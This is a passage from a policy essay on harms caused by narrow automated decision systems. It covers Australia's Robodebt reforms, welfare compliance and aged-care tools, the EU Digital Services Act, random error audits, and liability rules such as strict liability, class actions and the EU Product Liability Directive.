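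The Digital Services Act is more relevant to recommender systems. Platforms with at least 45 million users in the EU must assess whether their design, including how they rank content, creates risks to fundamental rights or public security, and must reduce those risks. Regulators don't need to prove that a particular post led to a particular attack, which nobody has been able to establish for Myanmar. However, the law protects people in the EU and would not have applied to Facebook's service in Myanmar.

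#### Australia's unfinished reforms

Carney reports that Australia has repaired much of the system for individual complaints since Robodebt. The tribunal can no longer keep its first-level rulings against the government out of public view, its leaders must refer systemic problems to ministers or other officials, and public servants must help the Ombudsman with investigations. But someone will still notice a pattern only if enough people appeal, and Carney considers this far too weak a safeguard against mass harm.

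The government has been slower to regulate automation itself. The Royal Commission made recommendations on this in 2023, but a government consultation paper in 2024 left out oversight and enforcement. In its *AI Consumer safety priorities* of July 2026, the Australian Government promised a framework for automated decisions in federal agencies. Henry Fraser, of the Queensland University of Technology's law school, points out that this renews a commitment to a reform the commission recommended three years earlier.

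In *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026), Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, blamed a culture that put budgets ahead of people and called for legislation with mandatory safeguards. According to Wright's *No more Robodebt* (2026), her bill would carry out the commission's two recommendations on automation, which the government has accepted but not implemented. OPAX's tracking page for the bill, *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), records no progress since the day she introduced it.

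The transparency duty that starts on December 10 is more modest. OAIC's *Automated Decision-Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1) Issues Paper* (2026), from the national privacy regulator, explains that it covers simple rule-based programs as well as machine learning. An agency running a scheme like Robodebt would therefore have to disclose it in its privacy policy, but it wouldn't have to notify each person, and the duty gives nobody a right to challenge a decision. Western Australia went further. Since July 1, 2026, regulated bodies there have had to notify people of significant automated decisions and let them ask for human intervention.

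Even basic disclosure would be an improvement. In October 2025, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner checked what 23 federal agencies with legal authority to automate decisions had published under freedom of information rules. Only 17%, or about four agencies, disclosed using automation to make decisions.

Meanwhile, automated systems are causing new problems, among them the Targeted Compliance Framework, which penalizes jobseekers who miss appointments or other obligations. Carney reports that parliament changed some of the framework's penalties from mandatory to discretionary, but the software didn't reflect the change. In a single quarter, about 195,000 of the 641,000 people subject to the system's requirements had their payments suspended. *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* (Brookes, 2026) reports that the government was due to bring back some of the most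 severe penalties in late October 2026, more than two years after it began suspending them.

In aged care, a computer tool determines how much support people receive. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found in October that assessors couldn't change its result even when they thought it was clinically inappropriate (EconoTimes, *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions*, 2026). The government expects to introduce reviews for exceptional cases in January 2027.

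#### Finding repeated small harms

Incident reports can capture diffuse harm if the rules allow small cases to add up, as the OECD's definitions do, but someone still has to notice the cases and connect them. Regular random checks would be more reliable than waiting for complaints. If a third of an agency's debts were wrong, a check of 100 randomly chosen debts would almost certainly find at least 20 mistakes, even if none of the people affected had appealed.

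An agency could publish the error rate and stop the system if the rate passed a fixed limit. This would be close to the numerical guarantee Aguirre wants for autonomous systems. Independent reviewers would need to check the method's legal basis as well as its arithmetic.

Such checks could be hard to fund. Carney suggests Australia's AI Safety Institute might take on some of the auditing the Royal Commission recommended, but Fraser considers its budget too small for the work people already expect of it.

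#### Liability for narrow systems

Under Aguirre's proposals, narrow systems would normally keep ordinary fault-based liability, which would leave some diffuse harm uncompensated. Suppose a faulty program takes A$500 from each of 100,000 people, and suing would cost each of them A$5,000. None of them has a financial reason to sue alone, so the owner keeps A$50 million.

Class actions help because victims can share the cost of suing. Robodebt's victims won refunds and compensation through a class action, but it took years. Strict liability for high-stakes uses of narrow software would remove the need to prove fault. It would work best alongside class actions, since a person with a small loss may not sue even when the case is easy to win.

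*Keep The Future Human* includes some measures that would apply to narrower systems. Aguirre wants developers to be liable if their systems impersonate people, and suggests that laws on privacy, data rights and manipulation could reduce some of the harm from addictive feeds. He also proposes AI assistants with a legal duty of loyalty to their users, like a lawyer's duty to a client. None of these measures would help someone whose government demands repayment of a debt they don't owe.

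The EU's new Product Liability Directive extends strict liability to software, whether or not it counts as AI. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and damage to property or personal data, but not purely financial losses or discrimination. A family wrongly told it owed a debt could therefore claim only if the debt had also made someone ill and a court accepted that the software was defective.
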